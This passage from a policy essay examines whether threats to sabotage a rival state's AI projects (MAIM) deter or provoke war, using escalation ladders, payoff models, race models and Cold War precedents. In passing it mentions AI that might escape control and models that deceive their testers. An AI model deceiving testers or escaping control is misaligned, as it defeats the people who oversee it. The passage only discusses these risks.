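State A may see even a mild response as the first stage of an attack. Baloogan Campaign Wiki's *Kahn's Escalation Ladder* quotes Kahn as saying that the upper rungs "cast a long shadow" over events well below them. A request to inspect a data centre is more alarming from a state that has threatened to destroy data centres, because State A may suspect that the inspectors are choosing targets.

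Early sabotage is especially easy to misread. Hendrycks and Khoja would use it to send a message if talks failed, and they argue that MAIM can deter even if nobody knows who carried out the sabotage. But the message works only if State A notices the sabotage and understands what it means. Hendrycks and colleagues point out that training runs often behave unpredictably, which makes sabotage easier to hide. State A might therefore dismiss sabotage as a software fault and carry on, or retaliate after a fault that it mistook for sabotage. Even if it identified the sabotage correctly, it would not know whether State B meant to stop there.

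Kahn's warning about broken conventions applies here too. States already break into each other's computers, so the rule against doing so is much weaker than the rule against using nuclear weapons. But if damaging a rival's AI project became an ordinary way to express concern, State B would no longer have a clear limit on how far to go.

State B can reduce the danger by announcing each response, the reason for it, its limits and what would end it. The MIRI draft requires such a statement only for Protective Actions, but it would be useful for every response from the temporary halt upwards. Responses should also stay within the field of AI. Kahn treated retaliation in a separate arena as a form of escalation, and a dispute over a training run would become harder to contain if State B answered it with naval exercises near Taiwan.

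De-escalating can also be hard because, as Kahn noted, it usually takes two sides to make an agreement. If measures expired on a fixed date unless inspectors found a continuing breach, neither government would have to make the first concession.

State A would still have reason to doubt State B's announcements, since a state planning a larger attack would also claim to have limited aims. State A would therefore look for signs that are harder to fake, such as State B keeping its own data centres open to inspectors and its armed forces at normal readiness.

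## Would threats to disable a rival's AI project deter it or start a conflict?

Under Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), forcibly disrupting a rival's AI project is the last step in escalation, but the threat of it is also supposed to deter states from racing to superintelligence and make them willing to accept inspection. An empty threat would do neither, and carrying out a threat at the wrong moment could start the war that a cooperative regime is meant to prevent.

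### The argument for MAIM

Oscar Delaney of the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), a think tank, breaks the argument into three premises in *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence*. For simplicity, he assumes that the United States leads and China disrupts its AI project, although the same logic applies to any pair of rivals.

1. China will expect to lose nearly all its power if the United States alone develops superintelligence.
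2. If it expects that, China will disrupt American AI projects enough to delay them by at least six months.
3. If it does that, the United States will back down rather than risk a world war.

If all three hold, the United States will not develop superintelligence on its own. Delaney calls this the descriptive conclusion. A separate, normative conclusion is that people should try to get the two countries to advance slowly together, with each still able to disrupt the other, because that would be safest for both. Someone could accept either conclusion and reject the other.

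Delaney gives the first premise about a 70% chance of being true, and each later premise about a 60% chance if the ones before it are true. Multiplying these gives about a 25% chance that all the premises are true.

| Outcome | Calculation | Chance |
|---|---|---|
| China does not expect to lose its power | 1 − 0.7 | 30% |
| China expects to, but does not cause a six-month delay | 0.7 × 0.4 | 28% |
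| China causes the delay, but the United States does not back down | 0.7 × 0.6 × 0.4 | 17% |
| China causes the delay and the United States backs down | 0.7 × 0.6 × 0.6 | 25% |

The 17% covers the cases in which war is most likely, and it is two-thirds as large as the chance of success. It is not an estimate of the chance of war, because the United States might rebuild and continue. These figures are one researcher's guesses, and small changes to them matter. The chance of success would be 51% if each premise were 80% likely, and under 13% if each were 50% likely.

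The second premise also counts only actual disruption. If China's threat kept the United States from racing, MAIM would have worked without an attack, so the 25% may understate the chance of deterrence.

### Preemption instead of retaliation

Hendrycks and Khoja give the fullest defence of MAIM. They argue that a state with sole access to superintelligence could invent and field new weapons faster than anyone else could respond, and that its rivals could not rely on its promises. Russia, for example, would not be reassured by an American promise to use superintelligence only for peaceful purposes. Critics at RAND, an American research organisation, called threats of sabotage "unilateral and coercive". Hendrycks and Khoja reply that the bid for dominance fits that description better, and that disrupting it can be proportionate self-defence.

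They also stress that MAIM works by preemption, like US efforts to stop Iran's nuclear programme, whereas nuclear deterrence works by retaliation. A state that acts first does not need weapons that can survive a first strike.

This matters because Wildeford and Delaney, in *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won’t work*, judge MAIM against seven features that make nuclear deterrence reliable. Hendrycks and Khoja reject the comparison in general terms, so the last column of the table applies their distinction to each feature.

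| Nuclear deterrence | The problem with AI | Does preemption need this feature? |
|---|---|---|
| An attack is an unmistakable trigger | Progress is gradual | Partly, because rivals must know roughly what is forbidden |
| States can see an attack coming | Projects may be hidden and capabilities hard to judge | Yes |
| States know who attacked | The culprit may be unclear | Much less |
| Retaliatory forces survive a first strike | They might not survive an AI-assisted attack | No |
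| Retaliation almost certainly succeeds | Sabotage might fail | Yes, disruption must be likely to work |
| Weapons do not act by themselves | An AI might escape control | No, this danger is a reason to disrupt the project |
| Both sides understand the situation | Few officials know about MAIM | Yes |

The appeal to preemption therefore addresses about half the items on the list. Hendrycks and Khoja add that nuclear deterrence has survived even though its assumptions have often been strained. They also say that MAIM only has to last for some years, until states can move to a regime with better verification.

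A checklist by David Abecassis of MIRI is harder to dismiss because it applies to deterrence of any kind. A state must be unable to reach the forbidden goal without crossing a redline that its rival can monitor and explain. The rival must have the means and the will to act. The threatened harm must outweigh what the racer hopes to gain, and the racer must care about that harm. Abecassis thinks MAIM has trouble meeting most of these conditions.

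A state that has to carry out its threat to disable a rival's AI project has failed to deter, even if it stops the project. The 2025 strikes on Iran are also an imperfect precedent. Iran had no nuclear weapons to retaliate with, whereas China and the United States could both strike back. Iran also suspended cooperation with inspectors after the strikes, and a cooperative regime cannot work if inspectors lose access after the first use of force.

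### What visibility does to the threat

A small game helps separate the objections. State A can restrain itself or race, and State B can wait or disrupt. Each cell shows the outcome for State A first, then for State B. The values are illustrative.

| | State B waits | State B disrupts |
|---|---|---|
| **State A restrains itself** | 0, 0 | −2, −2 |
| **State A races** | 4, −10 | −8, −2 |

If State B can see what State A is doing, the threat deters State A. State B would disrupt a race, because its payoff would be −2 rather than −10. State A knows this and restrains itself, because its payoff is then 0 rather than −8, so neither state attacks.

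If State B cannot see whether State A is racing, no pair of fixed choices is stable. State B would wait if it knew that State A was restrained, but State A would race if it knew that State B would wait. If State A raced, State B would disrupt its project, and if State A expected disruption, it would go back to restraint. The LessWrong essay *the jackpot jinx or why superintelligence strategy is wrong* objects that MAIM never settles into a Nash equilibrium, a set of choices that no player would want to change alone.

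That is too strong as a general claim. This game has such an equilibrium when visibility is good. Even without good visibility, it has one in which both sides act unpredictably, with State A racing 20% of the time and State B disrupting 40% of the time. The result is bad, because State B attacks a restrained rival in 32% of cases and State A races undisturbed in another 12%. Peace with restraint occurs less than half the time. Each government could be this unsure of what the other will do, even though governments do not choose at random.

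The two versions involve the same threat and differ only in the information State B has. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* likewise says that stability depends on each side having enough visibility and enough ability to disrupt, and that states could increase both.

Hendrycks and his co-authors expected the threat of disruption to give states the leverage to demand inspections. Abecassis finds this circular, because State B needs inspections to know when to carry out its threat but needs a believable threat to obtain the inspections. He thinks State B could avoid this problem only by threatening things that have no clear connection with dangerous AI, which he considers unprecedented and close to blackmail. Hendrycks and Khoja answer that states would start with ordinary spying and add verification later. That is possible, but MAIM would then be least reliable at the beginning, when it depended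 on spying alone.

### Would leaders recognise the danger in time?

State B also has to understand what it sees. Wildeford and Delaney point out that governments regard training an AI model as normal and firing missiles at a data centre as outrageous. MAIM would require them to reverse those judgements while still unsure whether superintelligence is possible.

In his later article, Delaney adds a reason to doubt that China would react. Influential people there seem more sceptical than their American counterparts that today's language models will lead to superintelligence. If they are wrong, China might be working on other designs when an American project succeeds. Good spies would not necessarily help, because even if they report what a laboratory is doing, nobody may be able to predict the consequences.

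The risk of conflict also depends on how fast AI progresses. China may have no chance to respond if progress speeds up too suddenly, and the United States may never gain a lead worth fighting over if it stays slow. Delaney expects the dangerous middle case, in which progress takes months to years, to give China time to notice.

Hendrycks and Khoja answer that security agencies need little persuading, because spying on a rival's technology and preparing to disrupt it are already part of their job. Chinese analysts are presumably as alert as American ones. This is a good reason to expect that plans for disruption exist, but a weaker reason to expect a head of government to approve one. Delaney gives the second premise 60% partly because that step would be psychologically and institutionally hard.

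Making leaders more aware of the danger could also make war more likely. *The Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, by Burdette and Demelash, develops a framework of the variables that push states towards preventive war and applies it to AGI. The newsletter Import AI summarizes their conclusion as saying that the race does make war more likely if people believe in powerful AI. It also describes a dilemma for government advisers, since informing leaders may alarm them and keeping quiet leaves them unprepared.

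Under MAIM, leaders will threaten a rival's AI project only if they believe in superintelligence, but that belief may also lead them to act without trying the lower rungs of the escalation ladder first.

### If sabotage only delays a project

Abecassis doubts that disruption could do more than slow a determined state. Developers can restore an earlier version of a damaged model, repair or replace equipment, and move work elsewhere. He compares such disruption to Stuxnet, the cyberattack on Iran's uranium enrichment, which he says probably affected only 11% of the centrifuges it could have reached.

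Abecassis also draws on two tabletop exercises, *Superintelligence Rising* and *AI 2027*, in which people play out a race to superintelligence. The American and Chinese sides often sabotaged each other in secret, and both kept advancing, but more slowly. He had not yet seen a game in which spying, cyberattacks or even military strikes halted AI development. He calls this a limited sample and doesn't say how many games it includes. The outcomes also depend on how much damage the organisers assume an attack would do, so the games are weak evidence about real projects.

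Hendrycks and Khoja are more confident. Besides the exposed data centres, they point to fragile chip supply chains that a powerful state could block for months or years.

A delay can matter even if the project recovers. The American lead over China in 2026 was about six to nine months, so a six-month delay, the minimum in Delaney's second premise, would remove most or all of it. But if both countries delayed each other equally, as they seem to have done in the exercises, the leader would stay ahead and both would reach superintelligence later. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum count this mutual slowdown as an advantage of deterrence over racing. The slowdown reduces the danger of losing control of AI only if researchers use the extra time to make it safer.

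*Seeking stability in the competition for AI advantage* (Rehman, Mueller and Mazarr, 2025) describes a further problem that delay raises. A state loses its AI programme whether it gives the programme up or a rival sabotages it. If the two outcomes are about equally bad, the state may as well race and hope that the sabotage fails.

In the game above, this objection concerns the −8 that State A receives when State B disrupts its race. Let L be the loss State A suffers if disruption succeeds, and R the value it places on restraint. Racing undisturbed is still worth 4. State B can deter State A only if its chance of successful disruption is greater than

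(4 − R) / (4 + L).

| Loss if disrupted (L) | Value of restraint (R) | Chance of success needed to deter |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | No chance is high enough |
| 1 | 0 | 80% |
| 8 | 0 | 33% |
| 0 | 1 | 75% |
| 1 | 2 | 40% |

The first row is the case Rehman and colleagues describe. Even certain disruption would leave State A indifferent between racing and stopping. In practice, L would be somewhat above zero because a state that races also loses the money it invested, but disruption would still have to be very reliable to deter racing.

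State B could raise L by threatening to damage more than the AI project. Abecassis calls this a move from deterrence by denial, in which the racer expects to fail, to deterrence by punishment, in which it expects to suffer even if it succeeds. Punishment is a stronger threat but is more likely to escalate. State B could instead raise R by restraining its own projects and sharing the benefits of an agreement. In the last row, deterrence requires only slightly more reliable disruption than in the third, without the heavy punishment.

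Hendrycks and Khoja reply that MAIM would be useful even against a state determined to race, because disruption would make the race slower and more expensive. If states reserved their most severe threats for intelligence recursion, a racer would have reason to choose less dangerous methods. They do not think a real government would race regardless of such a response.

These benefits are real, but states that repeatedly sabotage one another and keep racing, even if more slowly, have not been deterred. Abecassis accepts that fear of losing a huge investment might hold back a cautious government. He also thinks uncertainty about superintelligence could have the opposite effect, if leaders assumed the worst about their rivals and took risks they would normally avoid.

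### Projects that are harder to disable

State A could respond to the threat by protecting its AI. Wildeford and Delaney expect that a sufficiently motivated government might use fortified sites or spread the work across many places. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum see a particular danger if projects became very resistant to cyberattack and other sabotage short of force, because rivals could then threaten only military attack.

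Hendrycks and Khoja answer that protection would take so much time and effort that a racer would fall behind. But a state nine months ahead has time for more protection than one level with its rival, so their answer is weakest for the state that MAIM most needs to deter. They also assume that the danger is still some way off. Once laboratories can automate much of their work, the time and effort might seem small compared with the value of what is being protected.

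MAIM therefore works best if states choose to stay vulnerable. Delaney suggests that its supporters should back the remote data centres that Hendrycks and his co-authors recommended, and should not want laboratories to adopt the highest level of cybersecurity. Remote data centres would limit deaths and the danger of escalation. Forgoing the highest level of security is much harder to justify, because a laboratory that foreign governments can break into is easier for them, and perhaps for criminals, to steal from.

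One defender of MAIM, commenting on Wildeford and Delaney's article, suggested that states could agree to keep their computing centralised even when they no longer had to. But two governments that could make and verify such an agreement would already have much of a cooperative regime. *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability* (Frelinger and Mueller, 2026) recommends the opposite approach, making the AI ecosystem more resilient.

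### Could disruption start a war?

An attack on a nuclear power's most valuable technology could provoke a response of any size. Wildeford and Delaney note that the 2018 US Nuclear Posture Review left open a nuclear response to a sufficiently damaging cyberattack. China's leaders might prefer the risk of American dominance to the risk of nuclear war. If American leaders expected this, they could ignore China's threats to disable American AI projects.

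Hendrycks and Khoja use the same kind of American warning to show that vague redlines can deter. They may well be right, but if the warning has deterred rivals from attacking the American power grid, it could also deter them from attacking American data centres. In the game, suppose fear of retaliation lowers State B's payoff from disrupting from −2 to −12. State B would then wait even while watching State A race, because its payoff from waiting would be −10.

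The chance that an attack will fail weakens the threat further. If State B would lose 2 by attacking and another 10 from an undisturbed race, attacking a racer makes sense as long as it succeeds more than 20% of the time. That threshold rises to 90% if State B would lose 9 by attacking.

Delaney lists considerations on each side. Nuclear-armed rivals have so far avoided major direct wars with one another. AI infrastructure is also part of the wider economy and the armed forces, so an attack on it could look broader than its planners intended. The United States might dismiss a Chinese threat as a bluff, because China has issued many "final warnings" with little consequence. But China could begin with small acts that showed it was serious and left time to negotiate, and it might offer to restrain its own AI in return. Politicians in Washington could present a mutual slowdown as a safety measure,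 which would be easier than admitting they had given in.

If the two countries were already fighting over Taiwan, attacking a data centre would be a much smaller escalation than in peacetime, and earlier threats would be a poor guide to what either side would do.

It may also be unclear who is responsible for an attack. Wildeford and Delaney expect advanced AI to make it easier to imitate another country's operations. Hendrycks and Khoja maintain that anonymous sabotage can deter a project, but other countries could be blamed for it. Delaney notes that Russia may have more reason than China to disrupt American AI, since Russia cannot compete. If Russia did so and Washington blamed Beijing, China could be drawn into a war over a threat it had never carried out.

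#### Signs from 2026

In August 2026 the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, published *Superpowers and AGI* by Jacob Stokes, a former White House official. The report considers what the United States could do if China were about to reach AGI first, which reverses the roles in Delaney's version. According to TechRadar's *Bomb Chinese data centers to prevent development of AGI*, Stokes thinks cyberattacks "might not provoke large-scale retaliation". He describes military strikes as the final option and the one most likely to escalate.

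*Military strikes on China’s data centers?*, published by the Chinese state newspaper Global Times, called talk of armed force against civilian infrastructure indistinguishable from terrorism and stressed that both countries are nuclear powers. It also argued that the global digital order would collapse once governments could label any country's supercomputers or chip plants a strategic threat.

The report is a think tank's analysis and the reply is a newspaper's editorial line, so neither commits a government to anything, but they give an early indication of how such threats sound to the other side. Hendrycks and Khoja hope that discussing disruption openly will build a shared understanding, but Global Times took this discussion as evidence of American hostility and of the need for international cooperation on AI.

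Data centres have already been targets in war. In March 2026 Iran struck Amazon data centres in the United Arab Emirates and Bahrain during its conflict with the United States, and TechRadar reports that the attacks knocked some American military capabilities offline. The strikes support the claim that data centres are vulnerable, but they are little evidence of whether a state would attack one in peacetime, on a nuclear rival's own territory, to stop a research project.

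In April 2025 Abecassis asked why states had not gone beyond export restrictions to threaten or sabotage one another's AI projects. They may not have believed in the danger, thought it too distant, or feared the response. Only the explanation that the danger seemed distant favors MAIM, because states could then still start making threats as the danger grew.

### Which objections apply to any race?

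Hendrycks and Khoja argue that objections to MAIM are often objections to racing to superintelligence in general. Their two examples are Rehman and colleagues' warning about premature attacks based on poor intelligence and Jason Ross Arnold's argument that AI progress is hard to observe. The table shows whether the same is true of the other objections.

| Objection | Does it apply to a race without MAIM? | What MAIM changes |
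|---|---|---|
| A state misjudges its rival and attacks too early | Yes | Readiness to attack raises the danger, while talks and inspections lower it |
| An attack leads to nuclear war | Yes | A ladder may slow escalation, but repeated threats may make force seem normal |
| Nobody knows who attacked | Yes | More sabotage means more chances to blame the wrong country |
| States harden or scatter their projects | Yes, to stop theft | The threat gives them another reason, and success weakens the threat |
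| Leaders do not see the danger | No, they would have less reason to fight | Nobody makes the threat in time |
| Sabotage only delays a project | No | The threat loses much of its force |
| A racer has little to lose | No | The threat may not deter at all |

Hendrycks and Khoja are right about the objections about escalation, including both of their examples. The last three objections concern whether MAIM would deter anyone, and pointing to the dangers of a race does not answer them. The two about delay and having little to lose, from Abecassis and from Rehman and colleagues, are probably the most damaging.

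Their claim that escalation is unavoidable among rational states that do not cooperate also goes beyond the evidence. Delaney's figures give only a 42% chance that China would both fear for its survival and seriously delay American AI. Threats based on MAIM could cause confrontations in some of the remaining cases, in which nobody would otherwise have attacked. They could also prevent a reckless race in some of those cases, and nobody yet knows which effect would be larger.

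*Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence* (Root, 2026) uses a series of formal games to model the race. When the games include risks that accumulate over time, such as misuse, loss of control and the spread of dangerous AI, those risks can create conditions for cooperation. This suggests that fear of AI itself may give rivals a reason to hold back, in addition to any fear of each other's weapons.

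### How much risk of war would be worth accepting?

The case for MAIM depends on what would happen without it. Delaney compares a nuclear war caused by MAIM, a negotiated slowdown that MAIM makes possible, and an American AI race that China does not disrupt. The value of the last two depends on how likely researchers are to solve alignment (making AI do what people intend) and how good the resulting future would be.

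His comparison can be turned into a rough threshold. Let a₁ be the chance of solving alignment during a slowdown and v₁ the value of a future shared with China. Let a₀ and v₀ be the same quantities for an American race. If nuclear war and loss of control are both worth zero, and MAIM leads either to war or to a slowdown, MAIM is better than the race when the chance of war is below

1 − (a₀v₀) / (a₁v₁).

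| Chance of solving alignment in a race | Chance in a slowdown | Value of a shared future, relative to an American-led one | Highest acceptable chance of war |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 80% | Equal | 37.5% |
| 50% | 55% | Equal | 9% |
| 50% | 80% | 30% lower | 11% |
| 10% | 50% | Equal | 80% |

The inputs are illustrative, but the range of results explains much of the disagreement. Someone who thinks a race almost certainly ends in loss of control can accept a very dangerous form of deterrence, but someone who thinks extra time would help only a little, or who strongly prefers an American-led future, should accept very little risk.

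The threshold comes from comparing MAIM only with an undisturbed American race. A verified slowdown reached without threats of attack might bring the same benefits with a smaller chance of war. Mazarr's *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence* proposes mutual restraint and resilience for that reason. If rivals would accept such an arrangement, even a 9% chance of nuclear war would be far too high to justify MAIM.

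## Can credible threats coexist with less hostile research?

A promise of restraint is worth little if a state can break it without consequence, so any cooperative regime will probably contain threats of some kind. Those threats also affect research that follows the rules. A laboratory that expects sabotage has reason to hide its work, harden its buildings and finish before anyone can stop it. However, AI safety researchers need time to test each model, freedom to publish what went wrong, and contact with people abroad working on the same problems.

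If State A hides its research, State B is also more likely to act on a false alarm.

### A threat needs an assurance

As Schelling argued, a threat works only if the other side can avoid the harm by complying. A simple calculation shows how much this assurance matters.

Suppose State A gains 4 from racing undisturbed, and loses 8 if State B attacks its AI industry, whether or not it was racing. Let b be the chance of an attack if State A races, and a the chance of an attack if it complies. Racing is then worth 4 − 12b on average and complying is worth −8a, so the threat deters State A when

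b ≥ (1 + 2a) / 3.

If State A is sure that compliance will keep it safe, a 33% chance of being attacked for racing is enough to deter it. The chance needed rises to 50% if State A sees a 25% risk of attack even when it complies, and to 67% if it sees a 50% risk. State B can therefore strengthen deterrence either by making sabotage of a racer more certain or by making its promise to spare a compliant state more believable, and a more believable promise gives State A no new reason to hide anything.

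The wording of the threat affects a. Suppose State A runs ten lawful AI projects, from drug discovery to safety research, and State B has threatened only to disrupt "any bid for AI dominance". Nobody in State A can tell which project State B might mistake for such a bid. If each has an independent 5% chance of provoking an attack, the chance of at least one attack is 1 − 0.95¹⁰, or about 40%. State B would then have to make an attack on a racer 60% likely, and State A would have reason to conduct all ten projects in secret.

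Now suppose State B threatens only AI research that runs without human direction, and only if State A refuses an inspection. The drug discovery team has little to fear, and it has a reason to be open, because that shows its work is not the forbidden kind. The value of *a* falls towards zero, and the threat again needs to be only about 33% certain.

State B can be clear about what kind of work it would attack while staying vague about how much of it would provoke an attack. Hendrycks and Khoja come close to this by naming intelligence recursion as the activity to deter and leaving the details to talks. Even this narrow threat could cover some safety research, because laboratories increasingly want AI agents to run safety experiments too, and a large group of agents doing so may look much like a recursion. The two states would need to agree in advance on how to register such experiments and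 let inspectors watch them.

### Osgood's small concessions

The American psychologist Charles Osgood looked for a way to reduce hostility without giving up deterrence. The Harvard Crimson's *Osgood Urges Tocsin to Continue Pursuit of 'Unilateral Initiatives'* (1961) reports his view that every Cold War move induced a military reaction and a "psychological mirror image". He found some hope in this, because rivals who answer hostile moves in kind may do the same with friendly ones.

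In 1962 Osgood published a full strategy called Graduated Reciprocation in Tension-Reduction (GRIT). One side announces a small concession, carries it out on schedule without waiting for a promise in return, and invites the other side to reciprocate. If the other side does, the next concession can be larger. Otherwise, the first side can try other small steps in different fields, but should not increase its risk. Each step has to be small and reversible enough to leave national security intact, as Harvard's Belfer Center explains. Osgood wanted the United States to keep its nuclear deterrent throughout, so GRIT did not require giving up threats.

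President John F. Kennedy knew Osgood's book, according to the Belfer Center. In June 1963 he announced that the United States would not test nuclear weapons in the atmosphere as long as other states did not, and less than two months later the superpowers signed the Partial Test Ban Treaty. Kennedy's concession probably helped, but the two sides had been discussing a test ban for years, and the Cuban missile crisis had recently frightened them both. In September 1991 President George H. W. Bush announced that he would withdraw most American short-range nuclear weapons, and Gorbachev announced similar cuts eight days later. This was much faster than negotiating a treaty, but no inspectors checked the cuts, which would be a serious weakness in an AI regime.

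State A could begin by publishing a method for detecting AI models that deceive their testers. State B might respond by declaring a large data centre, and State A could then invite State B's engineers to test a power meter at one of its own data centres. If State B stopped responding, State A would lose only what it had given away in its last step.

State A would also learn something about State B's intentions, but how much depends on the concession. Suppose State A initially sees a 50% chance that State B wants restraint, and expects a State B that wants restraint to return a concession 90% of the time. If a State B that secretly planned to race would return it 40% of the time, a single return raises State A's confidence to 69%, slightly above what it needed in the original trust dilemma. If returning the concession is so easy that a racer would do it 80% of the time, State A's confidence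 rises only to 53%. Joint statements and conferences are therefore weak evidence. Opening a data centre to outsiders is stronger evidence, because a state with something to hide would be reluctant to do it.

### How hostility makes a race more dangerous

Better relations might reduce the danger even if the two states keep racing. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) presents a simple model of teams competing to build the first powerful AI.

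Each team has a skill level between 0 and µ, with every value equally likely. It chooses a safety level s, from 0 (no precautions) to 1 (complete precautions). Precautions slow a team down, so its score is its skill minus s, and the team with the highest score finishes first. The winner's AI works safely with probability s and otherwise causes a disaster for everyone.

A team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0, and a rival's success at 1 − e, where e stands for enmity. If e is 0, the team does not care who wins. If e is 1, a rival's success is as bad as a disaster. In Katzke and Futerman's example, American leaders view a Chinese superintelligence this way.

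Suppose State A and State B know each other's skill, and State A is ahead by Δ. State A can then choose a safety level of Δ/e, up to a maximum of 1, where e is the enmity between them. If it were any more careful, State B would gain by cutting its own precautions and overtaking it. With a lead of 0.3 and an enmity of 1, State A's safety level is 0.3 and the chance of disaster is 70%. If enmity falls to 0.5, State A can raise its safety level to 0.6, which lowers the chance of disaster to 40%. Once enmity is 0.3 or less, State A can take every precaution and still win.

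Armstrong and colleagues also compare what happens when teams know more or less about each other. The table shows the results of their formulas for two teams, averaged over all possible skill levels. When µ is high, skill matters more to the result than cutting corners does.

| Importance of skill (µ) | Enmity (e) | Risk if nobody knows any team's skill | Risk if each team knows only its own | Risk if both teams know both |
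|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| 2 | 0.5 | 0% | 19% | 23% |
| 1 | 1 | 50% | 67% | 67% |
| 1 | 0.5 | 0% | 56% | 42% |

Halving enmity lowers the risk wherever there was any. Knowledge of the teams' skill is more often harmful than helpful, which surprised Armstrong and colleagues. A team that knows only its own skill takes large risks if it is weak, so the winner is reckless only when both teams are weak. When both teams know each other's skill as well, the leader takes risks whenever the race is close, however skilled the two teams are. In the last row, however, where enmity is low and skill gives little advantage, it is safer for teams to know each other's skill than to know only their own.

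Nobody can measure enmity or skill on these scales, so the percentages are not forecasts. The result about enmity is more useful for a regime, because governments can influence how much each fears the other's success. A promise not to attack a complying laboratory does not address this fear. State A also needs some assurance about how State B would use powerful AI if it developed it first, and perhaps a share of the benefits.

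### When does it help to know where a rival stands?

The warning about information looks awkward for a regime that relies on inspection. It depends partly on the assumption that the highest score always wins. Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2023), in *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races*, add luck to the model. If State A's score is higher than State B's by k, State A wins with probability

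1 / (1 + exp(−mk)),

where m is the decisiveness of the race, or how much a small lead matters. With a lead of 0.1, State A's chance of winning is 52% when m is 1, 65% when m is 6 and 88% when m is 20.

Learning a rival's capabilities can lower the risk if the two states turn out to be far apart, because they compete less, but it can raise the risk if they are close, because each can win by cutting corners. In an example plotted by Emery-Xu and colleagues, with enmity set at 0.9, public knowledge of capabilities is safer than private knowledge when m is below 6 and more dangerous when m is above 6. When luck matters a lot, a state gains little by cutting corners, even in a close race.

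Emery-Xu and colleagues illustrate the danger of secrecy with the missile race of the late 1950s. The Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev boasted that his factories were turning out missiles like sausages, and the US Air Force privately believed that the Soviet Union was far ahead. The United States responded by building missiles quickly. By 1961 it had 40 long-range missiles to the Soviet Union's four, and by 1965 it had more than 1,000. Emery-Xu and colleagues think the Soviet Union might have prevented this race by credibly revealing what it had. The launch of the Sputnik satellite, however, spurred competition by showing the United States that the two countries were closely matched, and President Dwight Eisenhower gave a delayed American satellite project new priority.

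AI could resemble either case. An American lead of six to nine months is fairly small, but if intelligence recursion could quickly turn it into a permanent advantage, the race is decisive, and regular public rankings of the two countries might encourage both to take risks. If progress stays gradual, the same rankings could calm a government that wrongly believed it was losing.

Inspectors can avoid much of this problem by reporting whether a state is keeping the rules but not how close it is to its rival. The yes-or-no capability test would do this. A satellite count of data centres or a detailed account of a laboratory's progress would reveal much more about who is ahead.

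Information is also more useful once states can respond to it. *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) models two firms that can speed up, slow down or pause AI development at any time. Safety research advances at a fixed pace. When the most capable AI gets ahead of safety research, both firms risk a disaster that would end their profits for good. Neither firm can attack the other, so the only penalty for racing is that the other firm races too. Fudenberg and Koh think the results might apply to the United States and China.

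Suppose both firms' profits grow by 10% a year when they race at full speed, and safety research can keep up with half that speed. By Fudenberg and Koh's formulas, both firms do better by slowing to the pace of safety research if racing carries a constant disaster risk above 5% a year. But they may still race even when both would prefer a slowdown. Racing is the stable result when the risk is low, slowing down is stable when it is high, and either can happen in between, depending on what each firm expects the other to do.

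The threat of a renewed race can therefore support restraint without any threat of sabotage, and it gives a complying laboratory no reason to hide. But carrying out the threat would require State B to resume work that might endanger both states. Restraint is also harder to sustain if firms can hide new capabilities for some time before release, because a cheat can then build a larger lead before anyone responds.

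However, faster detection can make an early stop less likely. In *Racing to Ruin* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026), two firms cannot restart once they stop, and neither is sure that the other is rational enough to stop at all. If trust is moderate, faster detection can at first lead each firm to wait until it sees the other stop. Even faster detection removes this problem. The United States and China could also avoid it by agreeing on one date for both to stop and placing inspectors on both sides beforehand.

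### Restraint instead of threats of attack

Mazarr, a political scientist at RAND, would give up threats of preventive attack altogether. He expects superintelligence to arrive in many small steps and at different times in different fields, with AI's discoveries still having to be tested and new weapons still having to be manufactured. If he is right, there may be no single moment when a rival must attack or submit. The more likely danger is a series of serious but limited incidents, such as a terrorist group using AI to make a pathogen, and bombing a rival's data centre would not prevent them.

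Under Mazarr's alternative, Resilient Equilibrium, the United States and China would formally promise not to attack each other's AI projects. The United States would use new AI capabilities with visible restraint, so that China had less reason to expect subjugation. It would also improve its intelligence on foreign AI, invest enough to avoid falling far behind, and protect its society against AI-assisted attacks. Mazarr compares this approach to the nuclear peace of the Cold War, which he thinks rested on each side's ability to survive a first strike and retaliate. He objects that MAIM reverses this by making the first strike a permanent policy.

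There is some evidence that pushing a rival behind could backfire. In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (Fernández Domingos and Han, 2026), 338 people played a race in pairs. In each round, players chose between a safe step and an unsafe one that moved them 1.5 times as far. Unsafe steps raised the player's own risk of a setback, up to a limit of 10%, 60% or 90%. Fernández Domingos and Han had predicted that players would be more careful when the limit was 90% than when it was 60%, but they were not. Players were more likely to take an unsafe step after their opponent had taken one, and when they were behind.

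Fernández Domingos and Han looked for these patterns only after their original hypotheses had failed, and they studied players in a short game, not governments. But if governments react similarly, sabotage that sets a project back could lead the surviving researchers to skip safety tests. How hostile the rivals already are probably matters too. In the formal model in *Safety Not Guaranteed*, a state that is behind and only moderately hostile does not use a risky technology until it catches up. Emery-Xu and colleagues cite related work in which a wider gap makes a race safer when enmity is low and more dangerous when it is high. Governments are also most likely to consider sabotage when enmity is high.

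One problem with Mazarr's plan is that it would protect American AI partly by hiding and dispersing it, which would make the chips much harder for inspectors to count. The United States could instead concentrate on protecting its power grid, hospitals and nuclear forces, and leave large training sites visible. The plan also depends heavily on AI progress being gradual. Mazarr accepts that leaders might act differently if they saw a single decisive threshold ahead. A state that had promised never to attack would have no last resort if a rival's AI began rapidly improving itself.

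Hendrycks and Khoja, by contrast, expect wary rivals to accept inspection only under pressure. The INF negotiations offer some support for both views. The Soviet delegation walked out in November 1983, when the United States began to deploy new missiles in Europe, and talks did not resume until 1985. But those missiles also gave the United States something to trade away in the treaty of 1987. Pressure seems to have improved the eventual bargain but interrupted talks for more than a year, which would be a long time in AI research.

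A conditional promise could reconcile the two positions. Each state would promise not to attack any AI project that inspectors could enter, as long as the host state stopped any forbidden work they found. The threat of force would apply only to hidden projects and to forbidden work that a state refused to stop. State A could then reduce its risk of attack by opening a laboratory to inspectors, whereas a general threat of sabotage might lead it to hide the laboratory. State A would still worry that inspectors were identifying targets, so the promise would work best with strict limits on what they could record.

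### Safety research that rivals could share

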